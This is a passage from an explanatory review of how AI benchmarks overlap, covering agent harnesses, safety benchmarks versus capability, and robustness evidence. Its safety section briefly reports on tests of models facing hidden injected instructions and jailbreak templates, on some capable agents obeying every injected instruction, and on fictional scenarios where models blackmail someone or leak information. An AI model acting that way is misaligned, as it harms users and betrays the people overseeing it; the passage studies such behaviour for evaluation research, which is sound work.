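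This harness component is probably real. It captures about 10% of the variation, whereas the largest component after the first would capture only about 5% if everything left were noise. The remaining components are all below 6%, too small to distinguish from noise in this study. They may still be real, because the study included only eight models, which can differ along at most seven components, and several of the eight are closely related.

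### How harnesses change the measured overlap

The Harbor researchers also estimated the average effect of each model and each harness, adjusting for benchmark difficulty. The best and worst models were 45 points apart, and the best and worst harnesses 9 points apart. The researchers conclude that the model matters much more than the harness.

That conclusion depends on the wide range of models. The strongest models from the three companies were only 11 points apart, so for someone choosing between them, the harness could matter almost as much as the model. The 9-point figure is also an average across benchmarks, which can hide a large gain on some and a loss on others.

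The harness can substantially affect a leading model's score. On Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks that the researchers selected from the larger suite, GPT-5.5 completed 28.0% of the tasks with Codex but only 19.5% with Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.7% with Claude Code. Switching to Terminus-2 therefore put GPT-5.5 behind Claude Opus 4.8, although only by 1.2 points, or a single task.

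The choice of harness can change how strongly two benchmarks correlate. Suppose differences between models account for 60% of the variation on each benchmark, differences between harnesses account for 20%, and the rest is chance. If each model uses the same harness on both benchmarks, the scores correlate at 0.8. If developers choose harnesses separately for each benchmark, the correlation falls to 0.6, even though neither the models nor the tasks have changed. Public leaderboards often mix harnesses, so their correlations are hard to interpret unless the harness is recorded.

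### Are 12 benchmarks enough?

The researchers chose 12 benchmarks that had low correlations with each other, and every other benchmark in the suite correlated at 0.7 or more with at least one of them. They conclude that about 12 well-chosen benchmarks capture most of the independent information in the suite.

The number 12 could be too high or too low. Noise lowers correlations, so the procedure tends to select noisy benchmarks. The 12 include the three smallest benchmarks in the study: CodePDE (5 tasks on solving differential equations), SLDBench (8 tasks on predicting how training results change with scale) and CyberGym (10 cybersecurity tasks). If size had no effect on selection, the chance of choosing all three would be less than 1%. Some of the 12 may therefore look independent only because their scores are unreliable.

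Chance can also make a benchmark look redundant. The 16 configurations are eight models, each tested with two harnesses, and a model tends to rank similarly with either. With eight independent models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, about 6% of the time. An unrelated benchmark compared with 12 others would have a roughly even chance of correlating that strongly with at least one, so the true number of distinct rankings could be well above 12.

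### Specialised work is harder to predict

The researchers also hid half of each configuration's scores and predicted them with a method based on an early version of BenchPress. The median error was 6.3 points, compared with 11.7 for guessing each benchmark's average. This is easier than predicting a new model's scores because, for about half of the hidden scores, the method had access to the same model's score with the other harness.

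The table shows some of the benchmarks with the largest and smallest errors.

| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Median error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchCodeBench | Writing code described in research papers | 212 | 22.1 |
| FinanceAgent | Finance | 50 | 20.2 |
| LAB-Bench | Reading figures from biology research | 181 | 16.8 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 100 | 16.3 |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | 150 | 3.0 |
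| BFCL | Calling external software | 123 | 2.9 |
| HumanEvalFix | Repairing short programs | 164 | 0.4 |

A small prediction error doesn't always mean that a benchmark is redundant. StrongReject and BFCL were among the easiest to predict, but the selection procedure also put them among the 12 most independent. This is probably because models' scores on each benchmark are close together, so any guess near the average is accurate to within a few points, but small chance differences decide the ranking.

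ResearchCodeBench, FinanceAgent and LAB-Bench are more convincing cases, because they had large prediction errors and were also among the 12. One component explained 78% of the variation between configurations on individual tasks in ResearchCodeBench and 70% in FinanceAgent, compared with an average of about 50% across benchmarks. Independent errors on each task would not produce such consistent results. ResearchCodeBench and FinanceAgent therefore seem to measure something real that the rest of the suite largely does not.

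However, it may not be professional knowledge. LAB-Bench stores its figures as files, so a harness without image tools puts a model at a disadvantage however much biology it knows. The researchers read records of the agents' work and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up on difficult LAB-Bench questions, especially with Terminus-2. Gemini sometimes replaced a correct idea with conflicting information from a web search. A technical fault that affected a whole benchmark could also make results on its tasks agree with each other but not with results on other benchmarks.

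### Three tasks in place of a hundred

For the 52 benchmarks with at least ten tasks, the researchers picked the three tasks whose results best matched the full benchmark. Rankings based on these three tasks had an average correlation of 0.92 with the full rankings. The correlation was 0.99 for WideSearch, a web research benchmark, and 0.75 for CyberGym. The researchers attribute the difference to how varied the tasks in each benchmark are, but CyberGym has only ten tasks, so its figure is unreliable. Using five of them raised the correlation to 0.94.

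The average is also too high, because the researchers chose the tasks using the same 16 configurations they then ranked. Even in a benchmark of 100 unrelated tasks, some would match the overall average by luck, and by a rough calculation, the best three would give a correlation of about 0.8. A fairer test would choose the tasks using some models and check the rankings on others.

The first component captured 32% of the variation across 5,896 individual tasks, compared with 67% across the 54 benchmark averages. The Harbor researchers interpret this as evidence of abilities that averaging hides. Some of the extra variation among tasks must be noise, since each configuration attempted a task only three times, and faulty tasks add more. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest tasks they examined. Some of these required a name or format that the instructions never mentioned, so correct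 solutions failed.

### Do ordinary benchmarks predict agent scores?

If agent tasks depend mainly on general performance, questions from ordinary benchmarks, which cost less to run, should predict agent benchmark results. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 recent models and four agent benchmarks, with the same harness for every model. Its method replaces an agent benchmark with 100 of these questions.

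1. It sets one model aside. For each of about 60,000 questions from 19 benchmarks, it correlates the other 13 models' results with their scores on the agent benchmark.
2. It selects some questions for the size of this correlation alone. It selects the others by multiplying the correlation by a measure of how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the whole pool.
3. It fits a regression that predicts the agent score from the selected questions. To avoid fitting noise in the agent scores, it uses many versions of them, each calculated from a random resample of the agent tasks.
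4. It predicts the score of the model it set aside, then repeats the process for each of the other models.

| Agent benchmark | Task | Average error in points | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answering questions with web and other tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software issues | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixing issues that include images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
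| SWT-Bench | Writing tests that expose a bug | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

The predictions cost about a hundredth as much as running enough agent tasks to get equally good estimates. They are useful for a first ranking, but their correlation with actual scores was weakest on SWE-bench Verified, even though their error was smallest there. This suggests that the models' scores on that benchmark were close together. The test was easier than predicting scores for a model from a new developer, because 11 of the 14 models had at least one other model from the same company in the set. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be larger for a model unlike those used to choose the questions.

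The selected questions are weak evidence about which abilities an agent benchmark requires. SWE-bench Verified contains no images, but 65 of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on it test visual understanding and only 7 test code generation. Song and colleagues suggest that most of the models already write code well, so coding questions no longer separate them. Some questions may also have been selected by chance. If about half of 13 models get a question right, and the question is unrelated to agent ability, there is a one in 860 chance that it perfectly separates the stronger agents from the weaker ones, in either direction. A pool of 60,000 questions could contain dozens of these. Testing the predictions on a model that was set aside checks their accuracy, but it doesn't show why any particular question was useful.

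An earlier study, *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict these results. It compared about a dozen models' scores on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding with their scores on software, command-line and customer-service tasks. Most of the correlations were weak, and many were negative. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU but differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

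Qin and colleagues took the ordinary scores from base models and the agent scores from the finished versions of those models, while Song and colleagues used finished models for both. Base models have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools. Two developers can start with equally good base models and then train them very differently for agent work, so the base scores would not predict the resulting gap in agent scores.

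The models in the APTBench comparison also had similar scores on the ordinary benchmarks, mostly between 80 and 90 on MMLU and on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and such a narrow range weakens correlations. With only a dozen models, an observed correlation of −0.2 would also be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4. PACE avoids part of this problem by choosing individual questions that still separate the models, instead of using each benchmark's average. Both results can therefore be correct. Ordinary questions can help to rank finished models even if a base model's average on a nearly saturated benchmark does little to predict the performance of an agent later built from it.

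Qin and colleagues also wrote questions that base models can answer, using records of successful work by agents and people. In one kind, the model sees a task and the steps taken so far, then chooses the next step. Scores on these questions had a much stronger positive correlation with SWE-bench Verified scores than MMLU scores did. But the comparison left out at least four models from the original analysis because their base versions were not public. One was Qwen3-235B, which had the highest MMLU score but did worse than many others on command-line tasks. Leaving out such models could have improved the correlation for any benchmark, so the size of the advantage over MMLU is uncertain.

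### Does SWE-bench test one routine?

In most SWE-bench tasks, the agent reads a bug report, finds the relevant code, edits it and tests the result. Sha and Zhao argue that this shared routine makes agents pass and fail similar sets of tasks, which keeps the benchmark's participation ratio low. They compared SWE-bench with BigCodeBench and with LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems from programming contests.

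| | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the correlation between two tasks | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Pairs of tasks with a correlation below 0.3 | 57% | 66% | 93% |
| Participation ratio | 7.9 | 6.2 | 28.9 |

The difference from BigCodeBench remained when Sha and Zhao reduced both benchmarks to 300 tasks and 50 models, with ratios of 7.5 and 19.7. A routine common to SWE-bench tasks could explain this, because an agent that is bad at finding the relevant code would fail many of them for the same reason. The tasks would then provide less evidence than their number suggests, as in METR's task families.

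LiveCodeBench counts against this explanation, because its contest problems don't involve searching a large body of code for a bug, yet their results correlate almost as strongly as those on SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite, another selection of similar software issues, has a participation ratio of only 3.7 among 84 agents, so the ratio can vary by a factor of two while the routine stays the same. Large differences in overall strength between the agents may matter more than the routine. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents solved more than doubled over the period that Sha and Zhao studied, and such a large improvement makes results on almost all tasks correlate.

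The second component in SWE-bench Verified almost perfectly separated pre-2025 agents from later ones. Sha and Zhao attribute this to a change in how agents search through code. However, each leaderboard entry combines a model with a harness, and both changed over the period. To tell which produced the component, researchers would need to run old and new models with both old and new harnesses.

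## Do safety benchmarks measure something other than capability?

Safety benchmarks test how a model behaves, for instance whether it refuses harmful requests, avoids repeating common falsehoods or ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Their scores may mostly reflect general capability, so that a larger model looks safer just because it knows more. Or the benchmarks may measure unrelated things under the label "safety", so that a good score on one doesn't predict good scores on the others.

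### Correlating safety with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for the first fault. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The first principal component explained 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then adjusted the sign of each safety benchmark so that higher scores meant safer behaviour, and calculated its rank correlation with the capability score. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average.

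| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
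| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. A developer could train a larger model, report higher scores on these benchmarks and present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Their estimate of around half depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Their list includes GPQA and a test of reading long texts because researchers had used both in experiments on supervising advanced AI, but both are plainly capability tests.

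"Safetywashing" treats WMDP as safe from being used to present capability gains as safety progress, because more capable models get worse scores on it. That is true, but WMDP scores are at least as predictable from capability as ETHICS scores are, so the benchmark added little new information about the models tested. It becomes informative when a developer removes hazardous knowledge from a capable model, because that model then scores better than its capability would predict.

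The choice of scoring rule can also make a safety benchmark partly measure capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. It correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20. For example, if one model is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But on yes-or-no questions, their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better score.

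All these correlations depend on which models were tested. Readers raised this in response to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post summarising the research. One commenter pointed out that newer models may be more capable and also have more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. Choosing more models with safety training could also lower a benchmark's correlation. In reply, adamk agreed, speaking for himself, that the correlations depend on the models and capability benchmarks chosen and do not show cause and effect. The 0.4 cut-off is also hard to apply with 26 models. Even if the models were independent, the true correlation for Discrim-Eval could be anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.64.

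The broad finding also held for the larger, newer set of models that Desai and colleagues tested. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models did worse on these. The paper's main results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

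### The same models in three different orders

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the second fault in agent-safety benchmarks by testing whether a developer choosing between models could use one benchmark's score in place of another's. They ran the official version of each benchmark on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and 18 models had usable results on three of them. In R-Judge, a model judges whether each of 571 records of agents at work is unsafe. In InjecAgent, the information that an agent's tools return contains hidden malicious instructions. In AgentHarm, an agent receives requests to carry out harmful tasks that take several steps.

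The table shows four of the 18 models. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognised as safe | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. Among models with results on both benchmarks in each pair, the rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The three benchmarks test different behaviours, so they can all be valid despite disagreeing, but a developer who swaps one for another may choose a different model.

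Some of Llama-3.1-8B's scores are hard to interpret. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and the model was one of the least capable in the group, so its high score may partly reflect inability to do the tasks. On InjecAgent, only 116 of its 300 answers were in a valid form, and its score of 0.32 covers only those. The score would be 0.12 if the invalid answers all counted as successful attacks and 0.74 if they all counted as safe.

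Wang and colleagues at first saw an apparent trade-off. R-Judge and AgentHarm correlated at −0.64 among their first seven models, suggesting that models that recognised safe behaviour were also more likely to do harm. Among all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. With only seven models, two unrelated tests would correlate at least as strongly as 0.64, positively or negatively, about one time in seven. The later figure is also imprecise, since it ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 when one developer at a time was left out. An apparent link with capability also weakened as more models were included, with the correlation between MMLU and the R-Judge score in the table falling from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20.

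### A judge that always answers "unsafe"

R-Judge's main metric is F1, not the metric in the table. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Precision is the share of records labeled unsafe that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

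F1 can also give the same score to models that behave in opposite ways. Llama-3.1-8B called nearly everything unsafe, and its other results imply an F1 of about 0.70. o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but missed almost half of the unsafe ones, and its F1 was also 0.70. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. It clearly separates the two models, with 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for o3-mini.

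How much R-Judge seems to overlap with capability depends even on the choice of metric. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.76 using F1 and 0.71 using balanced accuracy, but 0.16 using the share of safe records recognised as safe. A judge that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score on that last metric, so its low correlation doesn't make it the best of the three.

### Adjusting for knowledge

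Two tests may correlate only because models that know more do better on both. A partial correlation estimates how closely the tests would agree among models with equal knowledge. If *r* is the correlation between the tests, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with knowledge, the partial correlation is

(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

Wang and colleagues averaged each model's standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA to measure its knowledge. They then predicted each model's rank on the two tests from its knowledge rank, and correlated the prediction errors. This gives roughly the same result as applying the formula to rank correlations.

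The study compared the safety scores with success on τ²-bench, which tests whether agents complete tasks over a conversation. Knowledge correlated at 0.60 with τ²-bench and at about 0.6 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge. If knowledge were the only link between the two benchmarks, they would correlate at about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Their reported partial correlation, controlling for knowledge, was 0.19. This implies an unadjusted correlation of about 0.48, so knowledge seems to account for most of the agreement. With so few models, the study could reliably detect only partial correlations above about 0.6, so the 0.19 could reflect either chance or a real relationship.

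The strongest partial correlation, 0.72 across 19 models, was between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, which puts 50 forbidden requests into three templates designed to defeat refusals. Adjusting for knowledge made almost no difference here because knowledge correlated only weakly with both tests, at 0.08 with the jailbreak test and about 0.12 with AgentHarm (calculated from the GPQA scores in the paper).

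The 0.72 correlation therefore reflects direct agreement between two tests of whether a model helps with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues present it as evidence that the tests measure the same behaviour, not as evidence about safety in general. The estimate is also imprecise. When they resampled the models by developer, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and filling in every possible pair of scores for them gave correlations from 0.46 to 0.78.

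Knowledge had no consistent relation to the safety outcomes. In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak information, more knowledgeable models tended to behave less safely (the correlation between knowledge and safe behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models). The correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to 40, but this change could be due to chance.

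### Are there separate safety factors?

Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about factors, because they had only 18 models and five sets of scores (three from safety benchmarks and two from knowledge tests). The first principal component captured 48.7% of the variation with ordinary correlations and 40.8% with rank correlations. In random data of the same shape, the first component would capture more than about 44% one time in twenty, so the result exceeds that threshold with ordinary correlations but not with rank correlations. Leaving out Meta's models also reversed the sign of AgentHarm's weight on the component.

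A larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), did find separate factors across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. The first factor was strictness in refusing. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, and models that scored higher on either tended to score lower on a test of over-refusal (correlations of about −0.7). Desai and colleagues also found this trade-off, which an average of all three benchmarks would hide. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to strictness (correlation 0.01).

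The third factor is less certain. It depends mainly on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlated at 0.58. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the factor contextual harm, but it may partly reflect the scoring method, because these two benchmarks were the only ones scored by searching answers for set phrases. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two.

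### Variety, noise or a confused label

A low correlation between two safety benchmarks can mean that they measure different things worth knowing, that the scores are mostly noise, or that at least one benchmark is mislabeled. Lack of spread in the models' scores is the easiest problem to check for. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. W was 0.10, which they consider consistent with four independent aspects of safety.

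Two of the four rankings barely distinguished between the models, however. Of the 11 models in the calculation, ten resisted every InjecAgent attack and the other failed once in 50 attempts. On AgentHarm, eight models had harm scores between 0.04 and 0.12, a range equivalent to four tasks out of 50. A harder test can separate the scores. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak template, half of the models refused every request and the partial correlation with AgentHarm was 0.50. With three templates, the correlation was 0.72.

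The third benchmark, AgentDojo, did separate the models, and four of its five settings ranked them consistently. But in its results, every attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while none of InjecAgent's did, which is odd because both benchmarks test resistance to hidden instructions. Li and colleagues attribute this to capable agents following every instruction they see. But they calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's security score, which would invert the results if that score already counted successful attacks. Grok 4.20, the least safe model on AgentHarm and on the fourth benchmark, would then be the least safe on AgentDojo too, instead of the safest. Reading a few of the agents' transcripts would show whether the attacks succeeded.

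If the scores are spread out and oriented correctly, the next check is reliability. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half and estimated reliabilities of at least 0.96 for all three, so the choice of tasks can't explain why the benchmarks disagree. However, each model was run only once on each benchmark, so variation between runs could still explain the disagreement.

A confused label is harder to detect because developers often leave the concept vague. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or standard. Two benchmarks of "bias" may give different results because their developers meant different things by the word. Low correlations don't guarantee wide coverage either. In the same review, 81%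 of the benchmarks tested only for known risks their developers had specified in advance, and 68% used single exchanges instead of longer interactions.

Desai and colleagues test a benchmark's label by taking the average size of its correlations with benchmarks under another label and subtracting the average under its own. A positive result suggests that the other label fits better. For accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the result was 0.15 in favour of reasoning. In a typical BBQ question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. The mislabelling matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish. OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, passed easily,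 with results between −0.52 and −0.62 against three capability labels. Do-Not-Answer's label looks doubtful. It is labelled as a refusal benchmark, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it grouped with TruthfulQA.

When a benchmark disagrees with others, evidence that it adds useful variety has to come from its agreement with some other test. AgentHarm has some evidence of this kind, because it disagrees with R-Judge and InjecAgent but agrees with a jailbreak test that other researchers built. Even so, two valid tests with the same label may not correlate. Desai and colleagues compare this with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up scores for five signs, including heart rate and breathing. A baby can do well on one sign and badly on another, and the doctor needs to know both.

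## When do similar tests make a system look more robust than it is?

A robust system keeps working when conditions change, for example when a photograph is blurry, a user words a request differently or an attacker tries to mislead it. Developers usually support a claim that a system is robust by listing the tests it passed. The list is weaker evidence than it looks if a fragile system that passed one test would probably pass the others too.

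Suppose a system has an even chance of being robust. A robust system passes every test, and a fragile one passes any single test half the time. If *q* is the chance that a fragile system passes every test, then by Bayes' rule a system that passes them all has a probability of 1/(1 + *q*) of being robust.

| Ten passes on | Chance that a fragile system passes all ten | Probability that the system is robust |
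|---|---|---|
| Ten independent tests | 1 in 1,024 | 99.9% |
| Ten tests that amount to two | 1 in 4 | 80% |
| Ten copies of one test | 1 in 2 | 67% |

Overlap matters more to a sceptic. For someone who initially gave the system a 10% chance of being robust, the three probabilities would be 99%, 31% and 18%. But under these assumptions, a single failure would prove the system fragile, however similar the tests were. Overlap therefore weakens claims of robustness much more than findings of fragility.

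The effective number of tests computed from an ordinary score matrix can be misleading. Suppose half of all models are robust and pass every test, while the other half are fragile and pass each test independently with a probability of 50%. Any two tests then correlate at 0.33 across all models, because both detect the difference between robust and fragile models. Ten such tests have a participation ratio of only 5, yet passing all ten still raises the probability that a model is robust from 50% to 99.9%. A perfect record is weaker evidence of robustness only when test results correlate among the fragile models.

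Knowing that correlation isn't enough to determine how strongly ten passes suggest robustness. Suppose the correlation is one third. Fragile systems might differ in their chance of passing each test, with those chances spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ten passes would then give a 92% probability that the system is robust, and a hundred would give 99%. Alternatively, every test might give the same result for a third of fragile systems, while the tests are independent for the rest. Ten passes would then give 86%, and so would a hundred, because one fragile system in six has a flaw that none of the tests can detect. More tests of the same kind help only with flaws that those tests have some chance of exposing.

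### Variety of evidence

Philosophers have studied the general principle as the variety-of-evidence thesis. Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, states that more varied evidence for a hypothesis confirms it more strongly, other things being equal. However, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions in a model where an unreliable source of evidence gives random answers.

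Two passes on the same test can be stronger evidence of robustness than one pass on each of two different tests. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of working properly, in which case its verdict is always right. Otherwise it passes systems at random, one time in five. If a system starts with a 50% chance of being robust, two passes on the same test raise that to 88%, while one pass on each of two tests raises it to only 84%. The second pass on the same test is evidence that the test works, because a test that passes systems at random would rarely pass the same one twice.

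Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the assumption that unreliable sources are random and treated them as systematically biased instead. If a faulty test in the example always repeats its first verdict, two passes on the same test give only 69%, and passes on two separate tests are again better, at 84%. Systematic bias is the better assumption for AI evaluation, since a benchmark that misses a flaw once will usually miss it again.

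The thesis still isn't a universal rule. Claveau found that when sources are partly independent, more independence does not always strengthen confirmation, although Landes disputes how Claveau measured independence. Claveau and Grenier (2017) found further exceptions in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*.

Varied evidence is also hard to define. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon argue that tests can use different materials or rest on different assumptions without being independent enough to support a claim of robustness. For example, a system might pass both an email benchmark and a web page benchmark because it recognises a suspicious phrase that appears in both. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Schupbach suggests a more practical criterion, under which a new test adds useful variety if it could rule out a rival explanation of the earlier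 results. In this example, a useful third benchmark would leave out the suspicious phrase.

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (1981) warns that supposedly independent checks may share a cause of error, and he calls the result illusory robustness. His example is a dispute in biology over group selection, in which natural selection favours some groups of organisms over others. Twelve mathematical models all allowed for group selection, but almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then tested group selection on flour beetles and found a strong effect.

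Wade found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of the five, so any two models shared at least one. Both supporters and critics of group selection had built the models, so a variety of researchers did not guarantee independent errors.

### Fifteen corruptions of the same photographs

The best measurements of this problem come from image recognition, mostly from around 2021. ImageNet-C tests whether a model still recognises objects in pictures degraded by one of 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog or a change in brightness. Researchers usually report the average across all 15.

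Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how much these corruptions overlap. They trained identical networks, each on images with a different corruption, and checked whether learning to handle one corruption helped with another. For example, if training on motion blur gives 60% of the improvement on defocus blur that training on defocus blur itself does, and the figure for the reverse is 40%, the overlap score is the average, 0.5. A score of 1 means that each kind of training fully substitutes for the other, and negative averages count as 0.

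This method measures the effect of changing a model's training, so the overlap can't come from some models being generally stronger than others. Correlating the scores of existing models doesn't rule that out. The results were very similar for two network designs. Noise, blur and other corruptions that damage fine texture overlapped significantly.

Laugros and colleagues then compared a standard model with four that other researchers had trained for robustness. The table gives their error relative to that of AlexNet, an older network, so lower is better. The last two columns show results for new corruptions that don't overlap with any of the original 15. One covers the edges of the image and the other hides a square part of it.

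| Model | Eight corruptions with the most overlap | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four models improved more on the eight overlapping corruptions (10 to 22 points) than on the other seven (5 to 10 points). Three of the four did worse than the standard model on both new corruptions. ANT beats AugMix by about 2 points on average across the original 15, but AugMix does better on the seven that overlap less and on both new ones. Laugros and colleagues chose the new corruptions for their lack of overlap, so the two are not a fair sample of real conditions. Still, the results show that a model can improve on 15 robustness tests while becoming less robust in other ways.

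Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) made a broader comparison in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Developers often improve robustness by randomly altering training images, while avoiding the exact corruptions in the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues suspected that alterations similar to those corruptions could still inflate the results. For instance, overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces an effect much like motion blur.

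To test this, they built 30 new corruptions and used a neural network's internal representation of the images to pick the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severity so that a model with standard training had an error rate of roughly 58% on both benchmarks. The table shows how much four training methods reduced that error, in percentage points.

| Training method | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on dissimilar corruptions |
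|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C. On corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, AugMix keeps more than half of its improvement and Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and most of its remaining improvement came from one new corruption that also adds noise. Five models that did not rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent decline on the new corruptions, so greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the lost improvement.

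Part of this inflation comes from training that resembles the tests, which is a separate problem from tests that resemble one another. Each problem makes the other worse, because when many tests are similar, a training method that resembles one of them improves several scores at once. Applying 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images produces 3.75 million pictures, but only 15 kinds of corruption. Mintun and colleagues point out that this is a tiny sample of corruptions, and they recommend keeping some dissimilar ones back for a final test.

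### When a new test repeats the old ranking

Another way to test robustness is to collect images from new places or sources. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on such images with their accuracy on ordinary test images. With the ends of the accuracy scale stretched, the results often lay almost exactly on a straight line. Across 219 models, accuracy on ImageNet explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a newer set of similar images. By the participation ratio, these two tests together count as 1.002 tests.

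This can be good news, since improving ordinary accuracy also improves accuracy on new data. But one exception was Camelyon17, which tests whether models can recognise tumours in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. *Accuracy on the Line* therefore doesn't show that ordinary accuracy is generally enough, and *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) describes how the relationship can even become negative.

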